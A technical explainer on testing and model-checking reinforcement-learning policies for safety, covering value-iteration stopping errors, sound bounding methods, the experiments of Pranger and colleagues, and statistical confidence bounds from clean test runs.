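The guarantee holds only for deterministic, memoryless policies. For policies that choose actions at random, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) instead builds the part of the MDP that the policy's possible actions can reach. Marzari and colleagues argue that verifying a policy with memory means considering every internal memory state that a real history could produce, and that identifying those states is hard.

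Pranger and colleagues also give up the full guarantee in a variant for very large models. They group similar important states and test only a fraction of each group, one fifth in the skiing game. If no test in a group fails, they count the whole group as safe. This can miss unsafe behaviour, as they acknowledge, because agreement between the estimates no longer proves anything about the untested states in a group.

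The proof also assumes that the estimates are exact, although programs usually calculate them by repeated approximation and rounding. Its most important assumption is that the model is finite and has the correct states and probabilities. The gap between the two estimates measures only the tester's uncertainty about the policy, so more queries to the policy cannot reveal an error in the model.

Suppose a policy takes the "safe" action at all 20 steps of the corridor, but this action carries a 0.5% risk each time. The tester queries every state and finds that both estimates are 1, so the gap is 0. But the true probability of staying safe is 0.995^20, or about 0.905. The value difference lemma, which *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) restates from earlier work, gives the total error as a sum over the steps of the run. Each term is the difference between the two models' predictions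 for the next state, weighted by that state's value.

If the model misjudges the probability of any set of next states by at most η, the true value over n steps can lie at most n × η outside the calculated interval. In a 200-step game, an error of 0.001 per step could shift the result by up to 0.2, four times the ε that Pranger and colleagues used. *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems* (Su and Rosenblum, 2013) calculates how much small errors in measured probabilities change a particular result, which can give a much smaller figure than this worst case.

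Verdicts with δ = 1 depend less on the model's exact probabilities. On the slippery floor, a state passes only if no series of slips can take the robot into the lava. Changing the probability of each slip doesn't change the verdict, as long as the model includes every slip that can happen. If the real robot can slide two tiles and the model omits this, a state that passed may be unsafe.

Without a step limit, omitting even a tiny risk from the model can reverse the result. Suppose waiting is harmless in the model but really carries a 0.01% risk per step. For a policy that waits forever, the calculated probability of staying safe is 1, but the true probability is 0. Hartmanns gives a related example in which a random walk's long-run behaviour changes drastically when the chances of moving forward and backward are no longer exactly equal.

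Such errors are hard to avoid. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) notes that modellers often cannot determine exact transition probabilities and that verification results are often highly sensitive to them. Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between model and reality among the field's open problems, since most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. Tangri and Calliess avoid relying on an accurate model by basing their decision on runs from the production environment. If their simulation is poor, they need more of these runs, but the safety guarantee stays the same.

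## Can the computed estimates themselves be trusted?

The convergence rule compares an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate, and the program that calculates them needs its own stopping rule. Pranger and colleagues calculate both estimates by value iteration, which starts from a rough value for every state and repeatedly updates each value from those of the state's successors. Without a step limit, the values may approach the right answer without ever reaching it, so the program has to stop at some point and return an approximation. If it stops too early, the two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

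### Why a small change does not mean a small error

Suppose a robot is stuck in mud. At each step, it stays stuck with probability 0.999, gets free with probability 0.0005 and breaks down with probability 0.0005. It will eventually do one or the other, and both are equally likely, so the true probability of a breakdown is 0.5.

Value iteration calculates this probability by starting with a value of 1 for the breakdown state and 0 for all other states. The first update of the stuck state gives 0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0 = 0.0005. The program usually stops when an update changes no value by more than a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.001, it stops here and reports a breakdown probability of 0.0005, a thousandth of the true probability.

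After k updates, the value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999^k), and the remaining error is always 999 times the latest change. With a tolerance of one in a million, the program would stop after about 6,200 updates with an error of about 0.001. For a state that stays put with probability p, the remaining error is p/(1 − p) times the latest change. This factor grows without limit as p approaches 1, so no single tolerance is small enough for every model.

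In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran this test in two widely used model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a small MDP where the correct answer was 0.75. With a tolerance of 10^-6, both returned 0.7248. Quatmann and Katoen also report that earlier work found the same problem in practical benchmarks. However, in *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) used PRISM's version of the test with a tolerance of 10^-8 and saw no wrong results in their experiments. The test often works, but users can't tell from its output when it has failed.

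### How the error affects a safety verdict

After k updates, the value of a state is exactly the probability of reaching danger within k steps. The program that stopped after one update returned the one-step probability as the answer for an unlimited run. If the safety objective covers only n steps, n updates give the exact answer apart from rounding, and the program needs no stopping test. For example, the stuck robot breaks down within 200 steps with probability 0.091.

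Without a limit, further steps can only raise the probability of reaching danger, so stopping early underestimates that probability and overestimates safety. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019) also describes this direction of error. It is harmful for a pessimistic estimate, which is supposed to be a guaranteed minimum. For the stuck robot, the program would calculate a safety of 0.9995. There is no action to choose, so the optimistic estimate is the same and the gap is 0. With δ = 0.95, the tester would put the state in the safe set in the first round, although the robot breaks down half the time.

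Failure verdicts remain valid because the optimistic estimate is also too high. If even that estimate is below δ, the policy misses the objective. When the objective is to reach a goal, stopping early underestimates success instead, so a pass is reliable but a failure may not be.

Exact pessimistic estimates never fall from one round of testing to the next. If the computed estimates fall by more than rounding could explain, the program must have stopped too early at least once. It may have stopped too early even if they never fall.

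### Approaching the answer from both sides

In 2014, Haddad and Monmege published a remedy, and Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues did so independently in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state. For states whose outcome is still open, the lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. Each update moves the bounds closer together or leaves them unchanged, and the true value always lies between them. The program stops when the bounds are close enough. The method is called interval iteration when it updates all states of the model.

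For the stuck robot, the first update gives bounds of 0.0005 and 0.9995, so the program clearly has to continue. After k updates the bounds differ by 0.999^k, which falls below 0.001 after 6,905 updates. On Quatmann and Katoen's MDP, PRISM and Storm both gave a correct answer with interval iteration, but needed about 300,000 updates.

A policy tester should use the cautious end of each interval, which is the upper bound on the worst policy's danger for the pessimistic estimate and the lower bound on the best policy's danger for the optimistic estimate. Every verdict is then valid wherever the calculation stops. The gap between the two estimates grows by at most twice the calculation's tolerance. With ε = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.001, the increase is at most 0.002.

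If δ = 1, even a tiny remaining upper bound on danger prevents a safe verdict. A program can avoid this by first searching the model for states from which danger is unreachable whatever the policy does, and setting their danger to exactly 0. Quatmann and Katoen include such a search in their description of interval iteration.

### Why end components keep the upper bound high

Suppose a robot on a safe tile can wait or drive on, and driving on leads to a crash with probability 0.2 and otherwise to the goal. The worst policy drives on, so the highest probability of a crash is 0.2. The lower bound reaches this value after one update. The upper bound starts at 1. Driving on gives 0.2, but waiting leads back to the same tile and so gives the tile's current upper bound. Each update takes the larger of the two, so the upper bound stays at 1 forever. Every number x from 0.2 to 1 satisfies x = max(x,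 0.2), so repeating the update cannot identify the correct value.

The tile is an end component, which is a set of states together with some of their actions. None of these actions can lead out of the set, and a policy can use them to get from any state in it to any other, so it can remain there forever. If an end component has several states, they can keep each other's upper bounds high. End components are common on the slippery floor because the robot's seven actions include idling and turning on the spot.

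The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. On the tile, the only remaining action is to drive on, and the next update lowers the upper bound to 0.2. Collapsing does not change the highest probability of a crash, because a policy inside an end component can always reach any exit, and staying inside forever causes no crash. Brázdil and colleagues identify end components as the only reason the two bounds may fail to meet.

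The optimistic estimate is easier to calculate. The best policy can avoid a crash by waiting forever, so the lowest probability of a crash from the tile is 0. Before the updates begin, a search of the model finds every state where this lowest probability is 0.

In a testing loop, the program has to look for end components again in every round, because each query deletes actions from the model. If the policy drives on, the query deletes waiting, and the tile is no longer an end component. If the policy waits, the query deletes the exit, and the robot can never crash from there.

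### Other ways to get a guaranteed answer

Sound value iteration, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, calculates two probabilities for each state s: the probability r(s) of reaching danger within k steps, and the probability q(s) that the outcome is still open after k steps. Let u be the highest true danger among the states whose outcome is open. In the state where danger equals u, the robot either reaches danger within k steps or is still in an open state, where its danger is at most u. So u ≤ r + q × u, which gives u ≤ r/(1 − q). The program does not know which state this is, so it takes the largest such ratio. The same reasoning with the smallest ratio gives a lower bound:

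lower(s) = r(s) + q(s) × min over s′ of r(s′)/(1 − q(s′))

upper(s) = r(s) + q(s) × max over s′ of r(s′)/(1 − q(s′))

These formulas are for models without choices, and Quatmann and Katoen extend them to MDPs. For the stuck robot after one update, r = 0.0005 and q = 0.999, so the ratio and both bounds are 0.5. One update is enough here only because the example has a single open state. In Quatmann and Katoen's experiments, the method was about 20% faster on average. It also helps with expected rewards, because interval iteration needs an upper bound to start from, and a total reward has no obvious limit like the 1 that bounds a probability.

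Optimistic value iteration, which Brázdil and colleagues summarize, updates only the lower values until they seem to have settled. It then guesses upper values, for instance by adding the tolerance to each lower value, and checks the guess with a few more updates. If an update raises none of the guessed values, they are valid upper bounds. For the stuck robot, the first guess would be 0.0015. An update raises it to about 0.002, so the program rejects it and continues, as it will for any guess below 0.5.

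One can also calculate in advance how many updates will always be enough. Suppose N states are open after collapsing and the smallest probability in the model is p. From any open state, the outcome is settled within N steps with probability at least p^N, so N × ln(1/tolerance) / p^N updates are enough. For the 196 states of the slippery floor, with p = 1/9 and a tolerance of 0.001, the result has 191 digits. Yet Pranger and colleagues needed only about 1.1 seconds to calculate the estimates for all rounds of their test. Brázdil and colleagues also consider such an advance count far too pessimistic for most models. A program that compares two bounds can instead stop as soon as they are close enough, however few updates that takes for the particular model.

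The table compares the methods on the stuck robot, with a tolerance of 0.001.

| Method | Updates | Calculated probability of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the value barely changes | 1 | 0.0005 |
| Interval iteration | 6,905 | 0.4995 to 0.5005 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic value iteration | at least 6,212 | 0.499 to 0.5 |
| Number of updates calculated in advance | 13,816 | 0.4999995 |

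For small models, linear programming avoids the stopping problem by solving a system of inequalities to find exact probabilities. According to Brázdil and colleagues, linear programming often performs worse than other methods once a model has more than a few thousand states. The slippery floor and the Barcelona model are well below that size. Rounding also causes errors in the iterative methods, which Hartmanns addresses by having the processor round lower bounds down and upper bounds up.

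### Exploring only part of a model

Someone who needs an answer only for the start state can skip much of this work. The 2014 algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues simulates a run from the start state. In each state, it takes the action with the highest upper bound and samples the next state from the model's probabilities. When the run ends, the algorithm updates both bounds in the visited states, in reverse order. It repeats this until the bounds in the start state differ by less than ε.

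If the tester is looking for the worst policy, the action with the highest upper bound is the one that might be most dangerous. Either it is that dangerous, or further updates lower its bound until another action takes its place. A simulated run could circle in an end component forever, so the algorithm collapses end components as it finds them.

The bounds are certain even though the runs are random, because each update uses the model's exact probabilities. Chance affects only how long the calculation takes. The algorithm visits likely states often and may never construct unlikely ones, since these add little to the gap between the bounds at the start state.

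Partial exploration is most useful when the whole model does not fit in memory, which Brázdil and colleagues describe as a problem for models with more than a few million states. It does not combine well with the two faster methods, because sound value iteration has to update all states together and optimistic value iteration lacks the upper bounds that guide partial exploration's search.

### Long-run averages and control

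Some policies, such as one that runs a patrol robot, have tasks with no natural end. A tester may then care about the long-run average reward per step. Value iteration calculates the highest total reward for one step, two steps and so on, and the increase from one total to the next approximates the average. Puterman conjectured in a textbook that value iteration could stop once the spread of these increases across states had almost stopped shrinking.

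Ashok and colleagues refuted this with a two-state example. In each of the first two updates, the totals increase by 0.9α in one state and by α in the other, where α is an arbitrary reward. The spread does not change, so the program stops. But the best long-run average is α from both states, because a policy can move from the worse state to the better one, although this increases the total reward only over a longer run. The error in the worse state is 0.1α, which grows without limit as α increases.

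If all states in a model have the same best average, the program can correctly stop when the largest and smallest increases differ by less than ε. In the example they differ by 0.1α, so the program continues if ε is smaller than that. For other models, Ashok and colleagues apply this rule inside each end component, where all states have the same best average. They then calculate which end components a policy should try to reach.

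A related problem is estimating the share of time a system spends in each state. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (Meggendorfer, 2023) shows that with PRISM's small-change test, these estimates can be arbitrarily wrong, even in a model with only four states. Meggendorfer's correction treats the share as an average reward, with a reward of 1 in the state of interest and 0 in every other state.

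In some control problems, a small change between successive estimates does guarantee a small error. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that designs a policy for steering a system towards a target at low cost. The program stops when two successive cost estimates differ by no more than a threshold in every state of interest. The paper proves that the program stops after finitely many updates. With a suitable threshold, the resulting policy keeps the system at or near its target, and its calculated cost is within a known distance of the optimum.

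Their proof needs conditions that rule out very slow convergence. Roughly, the cost of each step must increase with the system's distance from its target, and the total cost must not be too large compared with that distance. In their example, the error is at most about 14.4 times the threshold, whereas for the stuck robot it was 999 times the latest change. The computation took 18 updates with a fixed threshold of 0.001. Multiplying that threshold by a measure of the distance from the target reduced this to 12 updates and gave a stronger guarantee of stability. The results cover only systems without randomness and assume exact updates, so they do not justify stopping after a small change when the floor is slippery.

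### Which rule did the testing tool use?

Pranger and colleagues calculated their estimates with the model checker Tempest, but they do not state which stopping test or tolerance it used for value iteration. The choice of tool doesn't reveal these settings, because Tempest is based on Storm (*TEMPEST*, 2021), whose solvers users can easily exchange (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, 2020). By 2018, Quatmann and Katoen had already used the small-change test, interval iteration and sound value iteration in Storm.

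The accuracy of the estimates matters more for some experiments than for others. The skiing game had a limit of 200 steps, so 200 updates were enough for exact estimates. The slippery floor had no step limit, but early stopping is unlikely to have changed its verdicts, because safe verdicts with δ = 1 do not depend on exact probabilities and the values change much faster than for the stuck robot.

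The missing detail matters most for the drone results, because that test had no step limit and used δ = 0.95. If Tempest stopped too early, a state with a true safety slightly below 0.95 could have ended up in the safe set. Repeating the test with a sound method would show whether this happened. In the drone test that Pranger and colleagues describe in most detail, calculating the estimates took about 74 of the 270 seconds, so even a method several times slower would finish within minutes.

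## How many tests did it take to reach agreement in experiments?

Pranger and colleagues tested ten policies on four tasks and compared three ways of choosing the tests. Ranked querying, their own method, repeatedly queries the policy in the states with the highest importance rank. Random querying uses the same model, the same two estimates and the same stopping rule but picks states at random, so comparing the two shows how much the ranking helps. Plain random runs need no model. The tester starts the policy in a random state, runs it for a limited number of steps and records any failure.

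### The slippery floor and the streets of Barcelona

On the slippery floor, ranked querying reached agreement after 33 queries in five rounds, or 17% of the 196 states. By then, every state had a verdict. Random querying needed to query almost every state on average. Random ten-step runs found only a few of the failing states and could not show that any state was safe.

The difference between 33 and almost 196 is partly due to how long random order takes to reach the last state it needs. Suppose the gaps cannot close until the tester has queried ten particular states. A tester who queries all 196 in random order reaches the last of the ten after 179 queries on average, so any method that finds those ten early will look far better. It is fairer to compare how quickly the estimates tightened along the way. Averaged over all states, they also tightened faster with ranked querying.

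The time taken fell by about half, from 25.6 seconds to 12.3. Querying the network took less than half a second with either method, so making fewer queries saved little time by itself.

The number of queries also depends on the policy. The policy with 51 unsafe states took the 33 queries. The other policy, whose training runs had started from all over the floor, needed only one round of at most ten. Faults make the test longer because the tester has to trace each one back to the states that lead to it.

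The same thing happened in the Barcelona model. One policy took wrong turns at several crossings, and testing it took 24.7 seconds with ranked querying and 36.8 seconds with random querying. Random runs of this policy with a budget of 2,000 queries found about 13 states from which a run failed. The other policy drove optimally from every state, and ranked and random querying each took about 9.8 seconds to confirm this.

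### The drone

The third task was to fly a drone to a goal without hitting a building or leaving the permitted area, while wind pushed it off course. The model has 25,517 states. There were five policies, one for each level of wind noise. Badings and colleagues had calculated them in earlier work specifically to be safe, without using reinforcement learning, so we can learn less from these results about the faults that training leaves behind.

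| Noise level | Ranked querying (seconds) | Random querying (seconds) | Ratio | Avoidable unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 269 | 1,793 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 320 | 2,227 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,264 | 2,570 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1,383 | 2,844 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 2,422 | 4,016 | 1.7 | 775 |

(The paper's main text gives the times in the first row for a noise level of "0.2515", but its appendix lists them under 0.1.)

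The advantage of ranking shrinks as the wind gets stronger. Pranger and colleagues do not explain why, but a likely reason is that strong wind can carry the drone into a building from further away, so decisions matter in more states and the tester can skip fewer of them.

It is also unclear how much of the time saved comes from the method itself. At the lowest noise level, ranked querying was 1,523 seconds faster. About 112 of those seconds came from calculating the estimates, and querying the policy took 0.02 seconds with either method. The other 1,400 or so came from work that the paper does not itemize, perhaps rebuilding the model in every round, so a more efficient program might narrow the difference considerably.

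The last column counts avoidable failures, which are states from which some policy could meet the objective but the tested one did not. The model makes these easy to identify. If the optimistic estimate is below δ before the first query, no policy can meet the objective from that state, so the failure is not evidence against the tested policy. If the estimate falls below δ only after some queries, the tested policy's decisions caused the failure. At the highest noise level, the tested policy, which its designers built for safety, had avoidable failures from 775 states, or 3% of all states.

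If the model checker stopped its value iteration too early, the failure verdicts still hold, but an unavoidable failure could look avoidable.

Random runs with a budget of 50,000 queries and at most three steps per run produced 613 failed runs at noise level 0.75 and 1,120 at level 1.0. These numbers are larger than 15 and 775, but they are counts of failed runs, not of avoidable unsafe states. The budget allows about 17,000 full-length runs, and only about ten of them would start in one of the 15 avoidable unsafe states. Nearly all of the 613 failures must therefore have started elsewhere. Some began in states where no policy can meet the objective. Others may have been chance failures in states where the policy does meet it, since δ = 0.95 allows one run in 20 to fail.

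Testers without a model need another way to separate these cases. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run each candidate test on several trained policies and keep it only if at least one of them passes, because a test no policy could pass gives no information about a policy's quality.

### Skiing, and why clustering gives up the proof

The skiing game has about 2.2 million states, each a combination of the skier's position, speed and tilt. The policy must avoid every tree and pole, with δ = 1. To save tests, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states with a rank above 0.8 into clusters. They tried average cluster sizes of 25, 50, 100 and 150. They ran the policy from a random 20% of the states in each cluster and marked the whole cluster as unsafe if any run failed.

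Clustering reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, which Pranger and colleagues say they expected because they tested only a fifth of each cluster. The reduction was largest with the smallest clusters. In a large cluster, one failure marks many states as unsafe, so the unsafe region looks bigger than it is and the tester has to run more tests around it.

The total time fell by only about a third, from 127 minutes to 86. Running the tests took 8.5 minutes, down from 36, but calculating the estimates still took 40 minutes, down from 59.

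Testing only some of the states in a cluster does not prove that the rest are safe. Suppose a cluster of 25 states contains one unsafe state, and the tester picks five at random. The tester has an 80% chance of missing the unsafe state and marking all 25 as safe. With three unsafe states, the chance of missing all of them is still about 50%. At least 11 states would have to be unsafe for the tester to have a 95% chance of noticing. These figures assume that a run from an unsafe state always fails. In an environment with chance events, some of these runs succeed, so the tester is less likely to notice an unsafe state.

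Clustering relies on the policy behaving alike in similar states. This is plausible for most of a ski slope, but a neural network can switch actions between neighbouring states, and testers are looking for such exceptions.

Safe states can also be wrongly judged unsafe, up to 24 of them if one of the five tested states fails. This errs on the side of caution, but it means the failure set doesn't reliably show where the policy needs repair.

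Both errors can spread through the model. After testing a cluster, the program turns its states into sinks, which a run can enter but not leave, and counts the sinks of a failed cluster as safety violations. If a cluster marked safe contains an unsafe state, a run that reaches that state counts as safe, so the pessimistic estimate can be too high for all the states that lead there, including states outside the cluster. If a cluster marked unsafe contains safe states, the optimistic estimate can likewise be too low. The policy's true probability of staying safe may therefore lie outside the range between the two estimates.

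The stopping test cannot detect a wrong inferred verdict. A sink has no choices left, so its gap is 0 whether or not its verdict is correct, and the two estimates can agree everywhere on a wrong value. Only directly observed failures are certain, because with δ = 1 a single crash shows that a state misses the objective. A tester who needs a proof of safety could use the clusters to decide which states to test first, but would then have to query the untested states until the estimates agreed without any inferred verdicts.

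### What the comparisons leave open

The experiments don't include a comparison with an obvious alternative, querying every state and calculating the result once. Gross's tool COOL-MC, which *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) also describes, does this for the states the policy can reach from the start. A verdict for the whole model would require querying the remaining states too.

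On the drone task, making all 25,517 queries and calculating once, instead of repeatedly, would probably have been faster than ranked querying. Since 0.02 seconds was enough for at least one round of 500 queries, all of them would have taken about a second at most. The slippery floor task was similar, since random querying covered almost all of it with 0.4 seconds of queries. The experiments show that ranking saves queries, but queries on these two tasks were so fast that there was little reason to save them. The method should be more useful when each answer takes a lot of time or effort, for instance because someone has to set up a physical robot in the right situation, but none of the four tasks was like this.

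On the slippery floor, ranked querying left out states with a rank close to 0. Pranger and colleagues do not say how close, and they mention this cut-off only for ranked querying. If random querying had no cut-off, part of its disadvantage came from asking about decisions that made no difference. Restricting random querying to the same states would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the queries.

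The experiments also covered only ten policies on four tasks, so they are weak evidence of how large the saving would be elsewhere. The ratio of the running times ranged from 1 in Barcelona to 7 for the drone, and it changed more than fourfold between wind levels on the same task. The tester always had a complete model, so the experiments do not measure the effort of building one or the effect of errors in it.

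As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the method. Betten and colleagues mention verification by sampling a policy's decisions only in passing. Marzari and colleagues do not include the method in their July 2026 survey, and they note that verification over whole runs still lacks standard benchmarks, which makes independent comparisons harder. Two of the original researchers, Pranger and Könighofer, contributed to Rieder and colleagues' work on explaining shields, which does not test the stopping rule. The recent papers on TU Graz's *Bettina Könighofer* page are also mostly about shields.

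A replication of a related method gives a reason to replicate importance-driven testing too. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) re-examined MDPFuzz, a program that searches for situations in which a policy fails. Its developers had credited part of its success to a component that measures how much of the policy's behaviour the tests have covered, but in most cases the program did better without that component. Pranger and colleagues have released their code, data and tested policies, so other researchers could run the same kind of check on importance-driven testing.

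## What does stopping at a fixed testing budget guarantee?

When a fixed testing budget runs out, the guarantee depends on the testing method. If the method computes optimistic and pessimistic estimates, these remain valid, and stopping early only leaves some states without a verdict. Testing with independent runs supports a statistical claim, whose strength depends on the number of runs and failures.

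### Interrupting the bounds

Suppose the tester in the three-state example, with δ = 0.95, can make only one query. With the method of Pranger and colleagues, the policy's choice of c in s1 proves s1 safe and leaves bounds of 0.90 to 1 for s0 and 0.90 to 0.98 for s2. The tester can't yet tell whether s0 and s2 are safe, because 0.95 lies between their bounds.

The partial result is still useful. A safe verdict covers the whole run that follows, even if the run passes through undetermined states, so an operator could already start the policy from s1. The tester could also make a weaker claim, that the policy stays safe with probability at least 0.90 from every state. This claim holds even if the tester chooses the figure after seeing the results, because the bounds follow from the model with certainty.

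With a small budget, the order of the queries matters more. If the tester had queried s0 first and the policy had chosen a, all three states would have remained undetermined. A large budget doesn't guarantee narrow bounds. For the robot that could leave safely or wait at a 1% risk per step, the bounds are 0 and 1 until the tester queries that state. In a model with 196 states, the tester could use a budget of 195 queries entirely on the other states.

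If time runs out during a round, the tester can report the estimates from the last completed calculation. Including the answers received since then could tighten those estimates, so it makes sense to reserve time for a final calculation.

### What clean runs show

A tester without a model has to rely on runs. Suppose every run fails with the same probability p, and the result of one run does not affect the next. Then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to a small number α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

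(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

This value is the upper bound, because any higher failure probability would make a clean record less likely. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about −ln(α)/n, or roughly 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. After 300 clean runs, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the policy fails in at most about 1% of runs. After 30 clean runs, a typical number on robot hardware, the bound at the same confidence is 9.5%.

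| Upper bound on the failure probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Making the bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs, but raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more.

A 95% confidence level means that if the policy's failure probability were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would have been at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that this policy's failure probability is below the bound, because that also depends on how plausible a safe policy was before the test.

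A budget of 2,000 steps allows 20 runs of 100 steps or 200 runs of 10. If no run fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability per run is 13.9% for 20 runs and 1.5% for 200. But the 1.5% bound covers only failures in the first 10 steps, so it doesn't account for a policy that crashes later.

### When some runs fail

If the policy fails any tests, the tester needs an interval around the observed failure rate. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of calculating this interval and identifies which are sound for every possible failure probability.

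The Okamoto bound is one of the sound methods. It limits the chance that the observed rate is wrong by ε or more:

P(|observed rate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving for n gives n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²). For a margin of ±0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is also sound and needs fewer runs, because it uses the exact probability of each number of failures. Its upper end is the failure probability at which the observed number of failures or fewer would occur with probability α/2, and its lower end is the failure probability at which the observed number or more would occur with probability α/2. If there are no failures and the tester assigns all of α to the upper end, that end is given by the formula for clean runs.

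For a margin of ±0.01, the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701 runs. This worst case occurs when half the runs fail, and any policy worth considering should fail much less often. With three failures in 300 runs, the interval extends from 0.2% to 2.9%, while the Okamoto bound gives 0 to 8.8%. Budde and colleagues recommend Clopper–Pearson for estimating probabilities and advise against the Okamoto bound.

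Many textbooks teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution: the average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of n. This interval is unreliable when failures are rare. If no run fails, the observed standard deviation is 0, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0. For a policy that fails in 1% of runs, this happens in about 74% of tests with 30 runs, so the "95%" interval contains the true failure rate at most 26% of the time.

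Budde and colleagues found the same problem with expected rewards. In their example, most of the expected reward comes from a high reward that occurs about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the 95% normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, because all 500 runs miss the rare reward with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. If the rare event were an expensive crash instead, the tester would usually underestimate the average cost.

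A sound interval for an average reward requires bounds on the reward from a single run. In the Barcelona task, the total reward always lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, which generalizes the Okamoto bound, requires 2,952 runs for a margin of ±0.05 at 95% confidence. For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which puts a band around the share of runs below each reward level. The resulting interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

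A tester can't assume that a software tool uses a sound method. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default settings of statistical model checkers, which estimate probabilities from simulated runs. Of the eight tools that could make these estimates from a fixed number of runs, three used unsound confidence intervals by default.

### The cost of a claim about every state

All these intervals apply only to the distribution the tester drew the runs from. Suppose each run on the slippery floor starts in one of the 196 states, chosen at random, and the policy always fails from one of these states and never from the others. Its failure probability is then 1/196, or about 0.5%. A test of 300 runs has a 22% chance of missing the bad state, and the tester would then claim a failure probability below 1%. The claim would be correct, but a robot that starts in the bad state would still end up in the lava.

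To make a claim about each state, the tester needs runs from each state. Suppose the aim is to show that the failure probability is below 5% in every one of the 196 states, with 95% confidence in all the verdicts together. The tester can divide the allowed error of 0.05 equally among the states, which leaves about 0.000255 for each. A state passes if n runs from it are all clean, where

0.95^n ≤ 0.05/196

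This gives n = 162, or 31,752 runs in total. With 59 clean runs per state, each verdict would have 95% confidence by itself, but if every state were exactly at the limit, nine or ten would pass by luck.

The tester needs fewer runs if they make a claim only when every run from every state is clean. In that case, 59 runs per state are enough, or 11,564 in total. A false claim would require a bad state to produce 59 clean runs, which has a probability below 5% however many other states there are. But a single failed run from any state means the tester can claim nothing, which would almost certainly have happened with the policy that had 51 unsafe states.

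The number of runs needed per state grows slowly with the size of the model, but the total grows quickly. For the drone's 25,517 states, the same joint claim takes 257 clean runs per state, or about 6.6 million in total. Pranger and colleagues' budget for random testing on the drone allowed about 17,000 full-length runs, too few to start once from each state. No number of clean runs can establish δ = 1, a question the model-based method settled with 33 queries on the slippery floor. However, errors in a model can't affect the results of runs.

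### A reactor's protection software

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, discuss a test of the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to show that the software fails in fewer than one in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that requires a shutdown. A simulator produced demands in the proportions expected in real operation. Completing 4,603 demands without a failure supports this claim at 99% confidence, as the table of clean runs shows.

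The difficulty was what to do after a failure. The utility would have to repair the fault, and the regulator could then require the same test again, with no credit for the software's earlier successes. But Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass if it can repeat the test often enough, even if nobody repairs anything. A system with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000 per demand has a 1% chance of passing each time, and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

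Littlewood and Wright therefore count all demands and failures since testing began. They use Bayesian statistics, starting with all possible failure rates as equally likely and updating these probabilities with the test results. The table gives the total number of demands needed under two requirements, which they set so that a test without failures has the same length under both.

| Failures so far | Total demands for a 99% probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands for an 82% probability of no failure in the next 1,000 demands |
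|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 14,766 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 19,852 |

If the first failure occurs on demand 1,000, the first requirement is that the repaired software complete another 5,635 demands without failure, which is longer than the original test. If the first failure occurs on demand 4,602, only 2,033 more are needed. Under the second requirement, the new test is always longer than the original, and it takes 5,079 demands even when the first failure occurs on demand 4,602.

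Littlewood and Wright prefer the second requirement because users care about how the system will perform, which a bound on the failure rate doesn't directly describe. Under their starting assumption, the probability that the next m demands all succeed after n demands without a failure is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 demands without a failure, the system has only an 82% chance of completing the next 1,000 without one. A policy with 300 failure-free runs has about an even chance of completing another 300 without a failure.

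Both requirements assume that a repair never makes the software worse, an assumption that Littlewood and Wright acknowledge is not conservative enough. It is even harder to defend for a learned policy, because retraining can change the policy's actions in many states at once.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

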